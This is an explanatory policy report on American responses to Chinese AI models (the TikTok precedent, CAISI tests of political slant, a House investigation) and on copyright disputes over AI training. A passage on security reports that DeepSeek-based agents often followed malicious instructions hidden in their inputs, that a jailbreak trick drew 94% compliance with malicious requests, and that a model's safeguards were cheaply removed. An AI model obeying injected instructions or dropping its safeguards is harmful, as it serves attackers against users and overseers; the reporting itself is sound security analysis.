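The standards for federal purchases leave American companies and individuals free to use any model, including Chinese ones. Some members of Congress want to limit that freedom, and their closest precedent is the law that ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld that law because it protected Americans' data. That reasoning applies less well to Chinese AI models, because a company can download one and run it without sending any data to China.

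### The TikTok law in the Supreme Court

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024 covers apps controlled from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture* explains that the law bans distributing, maintaining or updating such apps in the United States. App stores and hosting companies that break the law risk fines of up to $5,000 per user, but users face no penalty. ByteDance could avoid the ban on TikTok through a "qualified divestiture". After such a sale, no owner from the four countries may hold 20% or more of the app, and the American business may not cooperate with its former owner on running the recommendation algorithm or sharing data.

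Congress feared that the Chinese government could obtain data on TikTok's roughly 170 million American users and secretly make ByteDance change which videos they saw. American courts treat these two concerns very differently. They usually strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content unless the government has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to act on it. They apply an easier test when a law's purpose is unrelated to content.

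In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025 without a dissent, the Supreme Court applied the easier test, intermediate scrutiny. It assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech protected by the First Amendment. It found that keeping Americans' data from a foreign adversary is an important aim unrelated to what anyone posts on TikTok, and that a sale would achieve this aim while leaving the app available. TikTok objected that Congress had also wanted to control content, but the justices concluded that Congress would have passed the law to protect data alone. They therefore did not decide whether fear of content manipulation could justify it. A lower court had accepted both reasons a month earlier. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately and welcomed the Court's refusal to rely on the manipulation concern.

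The Court based its ruling on data, which was the safer ground, but data was probably not Congress's only concern, since the law singled out TikTok. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the government may restrict a foreign product because of what it might lead Americans to believe, which is the main complaint about Chinese chatbots.

### A year of delays and a license from Beijing

The ban took effect on 19 January 2025, and TikTok briefly disappeared from app stores. Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He renewed the delay four times, although the law allows only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certifies that a sale is well advanced. The delays let ByteDance keep control of TikTok for a year longer than Congress had intended. The last one, ordered on 25 September 2025, ran until 23 January 2026,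 according to Chain Store Age's *TikTok stays open in U.S. with new joint venture*.

China began preparing for a forced sale in 2020. That August, weeks after Trump first ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government began requiring an export license for technology that recommends personalized content. ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to hand over TikTok's algorithm, and without it a buyer would have an app that could no longer choose videos the way its users liked. The rule gave China a veto over a sale that American law later required. In April 2025, with a deal close, Trump announced high tariffs on Chinese goods, and ByteDance told the White House that Beijing would not approve the sale until the two countries had negotiated over trade.

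Negotiators agreed on an outline in September, and the deal closed in January 2026 with both governments' approval (Lawler, 2026, *The TikTok deal is done, finally*). The deal created TikTok USDS Joint Venture. According to TechInformed, new investors hold half of the company, including 15% each for Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi company MGX. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the legal limit.

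The joint venture handles data security and content moderation, while TikTok's existing American entities keep the advertising and shopping business (Trivium China, 2026). A memo from TikTok's chief executive indicated that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property in the algorithm and license it to the venture for a fee. The venture is to retrain the algorithm for American users and keep it in Oracle's cloud. Asia Tech Review's *TikTok US deal looks like a major win for ByteDance* notes that the arrangement also covers ByteDance's video editor CapCut and its social app Lemon8.

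Licensing the algorithm solved Beijing's problem because ByteDance could keep the technology. It fits American law less well, since Congress had ruled out cooperation with ByteDance on running the algorithm. Trump's September order nevertheless declared the proposed framework a qualified divestiture. A defender of the order could argue that a company that licenses software and then retrains it in the United States is running it alone. The strength of that defense depends on the license, especially on who supplies the updates.

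ByteDance benefited from the deal. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) observes that the deal looks much like a plan the company had proposed years earlier. Built In cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance would receive at least half of TikTok's American profits. The US government gained firmer control over the data, which was the interest the Supreme Court had accepted. Moderation decisions also passed to a company whose ownership the president had approved, which gives some support to The Guardian's argument that the law increased the government's power over a speech platform.

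Rivalry with China explains the White House's handling of the law much less well than it explains why Congress passed it. An administration that saw TikTok as an urgent danger would probably not have let ByteDance keep it for another year. Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020 but later credited it with winning him young voters, and in 2025 it became part of his trade talks with China.

### CAISI's tests for Party narratives

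The AI product most like TikTok is DeepSeek's app. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described DeepSeek's website and app as a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. The argument about data applies to the app just as it did to TikTok. It doesn't apply to an open-weight model running on an American server, so the case against those models has to rest on their output, their security, or how much companies come to depend on them.

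CAISI's first evaluation under the AI Action Plan, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Testers asked 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

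Four times a small share can still be small, so a ratio gives little idea of how often this happens. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, gives a better one. CAISI enlarged the question set, added Spanish and Arabic, and calculated the average share of Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi's share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528's, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not directly comparable with those from September because the questions had changed.

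| Models tested | Published | Test of political content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 190 questions in English and Chinese | Four times as many misleading Party narratives as the US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Larger set in four languages | Agreement with about 26% of talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None reported | |
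| GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI | July 2026 | None reported | |
| Kimi K3, tested with the UK | July 2026 | None reported | |

The 2026 evaluations focus on other subjects. CAISI (2026) measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities and costs, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered security and safeguards, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. CAISI may have run political tests without publishing them, but its choice of what to publish suggests that officials had become more worried about cyberattacks than about propaganda.

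Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, argues that CAISI has found ideological alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in both English and Mandarin. The published results do not support this. Kimi K2 Thinking, released half a year after R1-0528, scored about the same in Chinese and low in English, and there are no scores for the three later models. DeepSeek's own models provide better evidence of tightening. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai indicating that R1-0528 was the company's most strictly controlled model up to then. Its release four months after R1's success fits the idea that Beijing tightens control when it feels strong, although one company's update is weak evidence of a national policy.

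CAISI's method also has a political side. An American agency decides which narratives count as misleading, and it tests only for those of the Chinese Communist Party. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Independent tests are therefore a useful check on CAISI's findings.

### Independent and European tests

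Most independent tests support CAISI's general finding. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, published by CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, summarizes a 2026 PNAS Nexus study of nine models' responses to 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the Western ones. Their answers were also shorter and more likely to dispute the question, leave out key information or include made-up facts.

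A refusal can also come from general caution about politics, and *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tries to separate this from censorship. It compares how often 19 models comply with requests involving harmless claims and requests involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless ones and 18% of the critical ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% and 83%. For ten of the models, compliance fell by less than ten percentage points from the harmless claims to the critical ones, so the drop is much larger in some models than in others.

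How much a Chinese model censors its answers often depends as much on the language of the question as on the model. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models. Alibaba's Qwen used Communist Party framing in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek did so in 78%. GLM-Z1, an earlier Zhipu model, answered all 32 questions accurately in English, including those on Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. People in the United States who ask in English may therefore encounter much less censorship than the Chinese-language figures suggest, while those who ask in Chinese encounter the levels those figures show.

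Taiwan seems to be an exception. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a test on the island's sovereignty, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both English and Chinese. R1's written reasoning included the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". The older DeepSeek Chat had scored five out of ten in Chinese. The test had only ten questions per language, but scores of zero in both are unlikely to be due to chance.

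European governments and institutes have examined what AI models say about European subjects. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security. CEPA, a think tank that works on Europe, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek inserted official Chinese positions into answers about Russia's invasion of Ukraine without being asked. On the killings in Bucha, it vaguely acknowledged international concern and added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". CEPA also discusses an audit by the group Policy Genome, which put seven questions about the war to six models from different countries. The audit can illustrate distortion, but seven questions are too few to measure how common it is. The Estonian finding matters more for policy, because Estonian users may know that a Chinese model avoids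 discussing Tiananmen without suspecting that it also slants its answers about a war in Europe.

### Whether derived models keep the censorship

American companies often adapt Chinese models before using them, so the original's answers about Taiwan matter only if the adapted version gives them too. Even how a company runs a model can affect its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from the mostly Western baseline models, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 sensitive questions about the United States, neither version differed clearly from the baseline.

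In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company, used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the "teacher" in distillation, a method in which developers train a "student" model on a teacher's outputs. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the researchers then tested both models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. The student generally did not keep the teacher's censorship. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the student answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

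CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the student model didn't learn DeepSeek's censorship. It had designed the student for financial reasoning. If most of the training examples were about option prices and cash flows, the student would have had little chance to learn DeepSeek's censorship about Xinjiang. A student trained on general conversation might learn more of the censorship.

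The result also applies only to distillation, in which a student model learns from a Chinese model's answers. A company that starts from the Chinese model's weights inherits the trained network itself, and removing censorship from it takes deliberate work. The American search company Perplexity did this in February 2025, when it retrained R1 on questions that the model normally avoided and released the new version as R1 1776. A company that adapts Qwen for hotel bookings has no particular reason to do the same.

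### The House report and the companies it examined

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had asked three companies about their use of Chinese open-weight models, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes the answers:

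- Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American infrastructure. An assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an outside developer recognized it.
- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.

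Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken a law. Chinese models made up 41% of the previous year's downloads on the leading website for open models.

The chairmen compare these models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove it. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) argue that models are harder to deal with than the equipment, since a company can download one, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The Cursor example supports their claim that models are hard to trace. DoorDash's answers weaken the comparison, because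 they suggest that many models would be easy to remove. DoorDash expected to need up to six months to replace a model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

Among the report's twelve recommendations, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight initiative, a standard for documenting where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, from work on federal contracts (with a narrow waiver), and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Those bans would not apply to Airbnb's customer service, but they could affect a software firm that uses Cursor on a government project.

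Censorship became less prominent as the investigation went on. In April the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) had written to Airbnb that Chinese models posed three kinds of severe risk, the first being that they manipulate and suppress information. The headings of the five findings in November cover how widely companies use Chinese models, why they choose them, the copying of American models, dependence on China, and security and behavior, and none mentions censorship. CAISI's publications show the same shift, and the new models' hacking ability was probably a major reason for it.

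In a letter to DoorDash quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committees' chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models can offer companies competitive performance, lower costs and more customization. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap". Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts Chinese models' capabilities at 90% of an American model's. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

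Chinese models' price advantage is fairly recent. In September 2025, CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost on average 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). By spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. A company that chose a Chinese model only for its price could reasonably change its mind within a year.

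### Bans so far

Most government bans on Chinese AI cover only government devices. Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, New York and Virginia followed in February, and the Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it. Australia also banned it from government devices, while Italy's data protection authority blocked the app for the public on privacy grounds. These early measures were mainly reactions to DeepSeek's app and the data it sends to China.

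American companies remain free to use Chinese models, according to a CNBC article quoted by Slashdot. In June 2025 lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* reported. Seventeen months later the two committees were still recommending such a ban. A milder bill, which advanced in September 2026, would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The committees' chairmen will lose their posts when Democrats take over the House in January 2027, but suspicion of Chinese technology is common in both parties, so their proposals may survive.

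### Whether to restrict the models

People who fear Chinese influence worry about its scale. Just Security argues that if Chinese models come to run search engines, office software and customer service, Beijing's version of history will become the default around the world. The tests show that the slant exists, but harm also depends on whether users ask about politics and believe the answers. The slant is more likely to matter when a student uses a Chinese model to write an essay on Taiwan, or a newsroom uses one to summarize foreign news, than when someone rebooks a holiday flat and will seldom ask about politics.

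Influence is also the weakest legal ground for a ban. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them, because the requirement interfered with the recipients' First Amendment rights. A company or researcher who wants to download Qwen could make a similar argument, and the government would find little in *TikTok v. Garland* to rebut it. Judges might treat a model more as a product than as speech, but that position would be hard to defend if the government banned the model because of its answers.

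The security arguments are stronger, though some have better evidence than others. Officials worry about hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but Albergotti found no solid evidence of them. The weaknesses that CAISI measured are better documented. In September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. When testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But these faults can be fixed. By July 2026, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2.

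The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security. Programming tasks rarely mention such subjects, but a company using the model to write software for a Tibetan charity, for example, would have no warning that its code might be less secure.

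Misuse by attackers is probably the most serious danger, and restrictions on American companies would do little about it. According to the House report, someone removed most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for about $4,400, which cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The committees also mention attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, reportedly carried out with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning DoorDash from using DeepSeek would not have protected those banks, but better defenses and faster sharing of threat information might have, and the committees recommend both.

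Dependence is harder to judge. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage even if Beijing does nothing, and *Two Loops*, by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, treats open models as part of a strategy for industrial dominance. The terms of access appear to be getting worse. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires companies that offer models as a service and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. A company that lost access could keep using the weights it had already downloaded, but its model would become outdated while it looked for another. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* adds that many Chinese organizations release open models, with state support but uncertain prospects of profit, which makes a single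 coordinated plan less likely.

Open weights have benefits besides low prices. A company can inspect the model, adapt it to its work and keep its customers' data on its own servers, which it cannot do with most of the leading American models. Access to the weights also makes it easier for researchers to find out how censorship works inside a model. More than 200 technology companies defended open-weight models in a July 2026 letter that did not mention China. Sobolik, in *America's NIMBY Problem*, calls the letter a "lifeline" for companies controlled by the Communist Party. The signatories had commercial reasons to want free models, but American developers who sell access to their own models have equally good reasons to want the free competition gone. Brookings notes that these developers are asking Washington to regulate distillation by Chinese companies.

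Competition with China led to stricter proposals in this case, including some that would burden American firms. A bill-of-materials requirement would make companies such as Cursor and Airbnb document the models in their products, even though many Republicans were arguing that disclosure rules for American developers would help China. Disclosure is still the easiest of the committees' proposals to defend, because it restricts no speech and customers have reason to want it whatever country a model comes from. Just Security argues that a label means little unless someone has tested the model and published the results. It estimates that a CAISI able to do this regularly would cost $60 million a year.

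If Washington decides to ban some uses of Chinese AI models, the Commerce Department already has the power to prohibit foreign information technology that threatens national security. It used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese technology in connected cars in January 2025. Neither measure was based on how the products might influence people's beliefs. A similar rule for AI could keep models that fail published security tests out of power stations and defense contractors while leaving researchers free to download them. It would also be more likely to survive a court challenge than a general ban on models that repeat the Chinese Communist Party's views.

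## Copyright, AI training and competition with China

American developers have also cited Chinese competitors when asking for freedom to train on other people's work. The best-known example is OpenAI's submission of 13 March 2025 to the White House science office, which was collecting proposals for the AI Action Plan. At the time, The New York Times and several groups of authors were suing OpenAI for training its models on their writing without permission.

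### OpenAI's argument

Fair use is a rule of American copyright law that allows some copying without permission or payment. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied, and the effect on the original's market. When judges consider purpose, they look especially at whether the copying is "transformative", meaning that it creates something new rather than a substitute for the original.

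The argument that OpenAI (2025) made to the White House has four premises and a conclusion:

1. More data makes better models, so access to data helps decide which country leads.
2. Chinese developers will train on everything, including copyrighted work, whatever foreign law says.
3. If American courts reject fair use, American developers will lose access to much of that material.
4. The American lead is narrow, and losing it to China would endanger national security.
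5. The government should therefore make sure that training counts as fair use.

OpenAI wrote that without fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over." It added that strict copyright rules would do little for authors, because Chinese developers probably had the same works already. It asked the government to monitor the lawsuits and weigh in where necessary, and to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American firms.

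The third premise is the weakest. A company that loses a fair use case can still buy licenses, but OpenAI compared only free access with no access and left out paid access. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, gives a reason for leaving it out in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026). He writes that licensing cannot scale to billions of works, and that the publicized deals cover a tiny fraction of the data that frontier models need. He is probably right about the open web, where nobody could find and pay the author of every forum post. But books and newspapers, the works at issue in the cases against OpenAI, are easier to license because they usually have known owners.

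The argument also has a legal gap, because the four fair use factors do not include national security. Judges may consider public benefits under the fourth factor, and *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, argues that they should weigh the national interest. But a judge who agreed would still have to explain why authors should bear the cost of a benefit to the whole country.

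### The publishers' and authors' replies

The New York Times argued in its 2023 complaint that chatbots trained on its articles compete with it for readers, and that lost subscriptions and advertising would leave less money for reporting. Authors have less to lose in total, but even a modest license fee would matter to full-time authors because they earn little from their books. In a 2023 Authors Guild survey, they reported a median book income of $10,000 for 2022.

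In March 2025 more than 400 actors, filmmakers and musicians answered OpenAI and Google in an open letter to the White House. They wrote that American leadership in AI must not come at the expense of the creative industries, which employ millions of people and sell their work abroad. OpenAI's own submission weakens the case for its request. In it, the company accuses the Chinese Communist Party of treating violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw", and the US government will find it harder to press that complaint abroad if it excuses unlicensed copying at home.

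The cost is greater for some copyright owners than for others. A newspaper publishes new articles every day and can charge AI companies for access to them, as News Corp did with OpenAI in 2024 and the New York Times did with Amazon in 2025. A novelist whose books are already in a pirate library can no longer withhold them, so she depends on the courts much more than the New York Times does.

### How far copyright binds Chinese developers

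China's Interim Measures require lawful training data and respect for intellectual property, and the Basic Security Requirements of 2024 direct companies to check the data for copyright risks and exclude infringing material. China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and AI training is not among them. However, the Supreme People's Court told judges in 2011 that in special cases they could weigh factors much like those in the American fair use test. In 2024 a group of Chinese legal scholars proposed an AI law with an exception for training, which suggests that existing law does not clearly allow it.

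Two early cases concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found a company liable because its website generated pictures of him. The court cited the Interim Measures, ordered the company to prevent such pictures and awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). It refused to order Ultraman's removal from the training data because someone else had trained the model. In the second case, users of a platform had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-ons that enabled a model to draw him. Courts in Hangzhou held the platform partly responsible and awarded 30,000 yuan, but they suggested that training itself could be fair use if it did not aim to reproduce the original expression or unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

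Awards this small will not deter a large company. The rules also do not seem to have kept pirated books out of Chinese models. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-VL* (2024) openly lists about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, among its data sources. OpenAI's second premise is therefore roughly right in practice, though wrong about the law.

But American companies had done the same. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and Meta also used pirate libraries. The main difference between the countries is that an American developer may have to pay a great deal for past copying and a Chinese one probably will not. OpenAI's phrase "unfettered access" also leaves out China's political screening of training data.

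### What American institutions decided

On 9 May 2025, the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, released what it called a pre-publication version of its report on AI training. It concluded that training on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative", as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) reports. But it also concluded that using vast numbers of works commercially to produce competing content "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially if the developer obtained them illegally, according to Crowell's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Third Report on AI and Copyright* (2025). The Office preferred voluntary licensing and wanted Congress to step in only if the licensing market failed. In response to arguments about the AI race, it claimed that the United States would lead best by supporting both its technology companies and its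 creative industries.

Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, the day before the Office released its report. He dismissed the Office's director, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the release, according to McDermott's *US Copyright Office Issues Report Addressing Use of Copyrighted Material* (2025). Joseph Morelle, a Democratic congressman, said it was no coincidence that Trump dismissed Perlmutter after she refused to support Elon Musk's wish to train on copyrighted works. The timing suggests a connection, but the White House was replacing officials across the government that spring.

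Two federal judges in California ruled the next month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. He also held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement paid for past piracy and did not license future training. It received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

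Anthropic agreed to the settlement in the same week of September 2025 that it announced $13 billion in new investment, so one very large payment did not stop it from competing. Some developers may still be unable to afford licenses for all their training data, because the settlement covered only a small part of what a frontier model is trained on, and a start-up could not have paid it.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the authors suing Meta had presented too little evidence. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases because of "market dilution", the theory that a flood of AI-written books can ruin the market for human-written ones even if no AI book copies any of them. Sag objects that copyright protects an author's expression but doesn't protect against competition. The theory matters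 a great deal to news publishers because a chatbot can draw away their readers without repeating any of their sentences.

Chhabria also rejected a version of OpenAI's third premise, calling it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. He reasoned that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from AI would find a way to pay for the works they needed. Neither he nor Alsup based his decision on competition with China.

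### The ROSS case and the government's brief

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training heard the national security argument from ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed. ROSS had built a search engine for lawyers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, pairing legal questions with passages from court opinions. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters's legal database, Westlaw. In March 2026 ROSS told the court that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

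On 1 September the U.S. Department of Justice supported ROSS's side of the argument, though in a different case. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the lawsuits against OpenAI, urged the New York court to treat training as fair use. The law firm Lowenstein, in *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, believes this was the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases. It came almost eighteen months after OpenAI had asked the government to weigh in.

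The department warned that rules that make AI much harder to develop give an advantage to "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered". It was more cautious than OpenAI about the size of the danger, taking no position on whether paid licensing was feasible or would threaten the industry's survival. It argued only that licensing would slow innovation and disadvantage American companies against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American copyright.

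Besides citing rivalry with China, the department argued that license fees would shut out small developers and act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". Trump had sued the Times for defamation the year before, and his dislike of the established press may explain the subsidy argument better than competition with China does. He had already said, when he launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025, that companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from, and that China was not doing so. His March 2026 proposal for Congress repeated that training does not violate copyright law, but suggested that Congress consider ways for copyright owners to negotiate licenses collectively.

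Under an existing law, copyright owners can claim compensation from the United States when someone uses their work for the government and with its consent. In a footnote to its brief, the department stated that it did not regard OpenAI's copying as authorized by the government or done for its benefit. The department asked the court to consider national security but did not offer public money to the authors whose work was copied.

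ROSS pointed the appeals court to the brief, and Thomson Reuters replied that the brief did not support ROSS's defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against ROSS on 29 September. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw.

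The ruling may not hurt OpenAI much. ROSS's product only retrieved passages from existing court opinions, whereas ChatGPT writes new text. The New York court is also in a different circuit and need not follow the decision. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), Madigan, writing for a group of copyright owners, nonetheless thinks companies like OpenAI should be concerned. Authors disagree about the decision. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, which favors wide access to written work, called it a disservice to fair use.

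The AI race argument has so far changed the government's position in court but not the law. When the Justice Department filed its brief, the cases against OpenAI were heading into summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide without a trial, and they were still pending in November. As Sag points out, Judge Sidney Stein is free to ignore the brief. If he adopts its reasoning about foreign adversaries, his will be the first major American ruling on AI training to rest partly on the AI race argument.

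### Japan and Britain

Japan changed its copyright law well before chatbots appeared. In 2009 it allowed copying for computer analysis and search engines, partly because Japanese companies feared that running a search engine in Japan was illegal while American ones took over the market. A broader exception, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work for purposes other than "enjoying" the thoughts or feelings it expresses, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner. Extracting word patterns from novels does not count as enjoyment, so the exception covers most AI training, including commercial training. Guidance from 2024 limits the exception, for example where a developer trains a model to reproduce a particular artist's work.

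Fear of falling behind helped to change Japanese law, but the feared competitors were mainly American internet companies. The reform also met little resistance, because in 2018 no machine could write a publishable article or draw a convincing comic.

British governments have tried to follow, with much less success. British law has allowed data mining for non-commercial research since 2014. In June 2022 the government announced a copyright exception for data mining for any purpose, hoping to attract AI companies, but dropped it in early 2023 after protests from musicians and publishers. In December 2024 a new government proposed an exception that would let copyright owners opt out. The following month, an official AI plan recommended making the British rules "at least as competitive as the EU".

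In the consultation's online survey, 88% of respondents wanted to require companies to get a license in every case, and 3% supported the government's preferred option. People with something to lose are more likely to answer such a survey, so these figures reflect how well creators had organized and are a poor measure of public opinion. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose what they had trained on. The Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 included neither the exception nor the disclosure duty, and only required ministers to report on the subject. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option. OpenAI had not been satisfied with the plan either, and had told the White House that an opt-out would create the same barriers as in the EU.

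Japan and Britain differ in many ways, but timing probably explains much of the contrast. Japan acted when the benefits seemed large and few people could see the drawbacks. By Britain's second attempt, the people who stood to lose had already seen what the models could do.

Japan's experience also counts against OpenAI's first premise. Japan has had one of the world's most permissive rules on training since 2019, yet no Japanese company is among the leading frontier developers. American companies took the lead while it was still disputed how US copyright law applied to training. Chips, money and researchers evidently matter more than copyright, at least where developers can get the data anyway. Japanese publishers have begun to challenge how AI companies use their articles. In August 2025, three of the country's largest newspapers, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, sued the American company Perplexity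 for using their reporting in its AI search answers.

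## The European Union's delayed AI rules and its dispute with Washington over platforms

In 2025 and 2026 the European Union came under pressure to relax its digital rules, both from many Europeans, who feared the rules were holding back their own companies, and from the Trump administration, which objected to their effect on American ones. European companies complained most about the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the danger they pose, while the administration objected most to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers platform content, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition.

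### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

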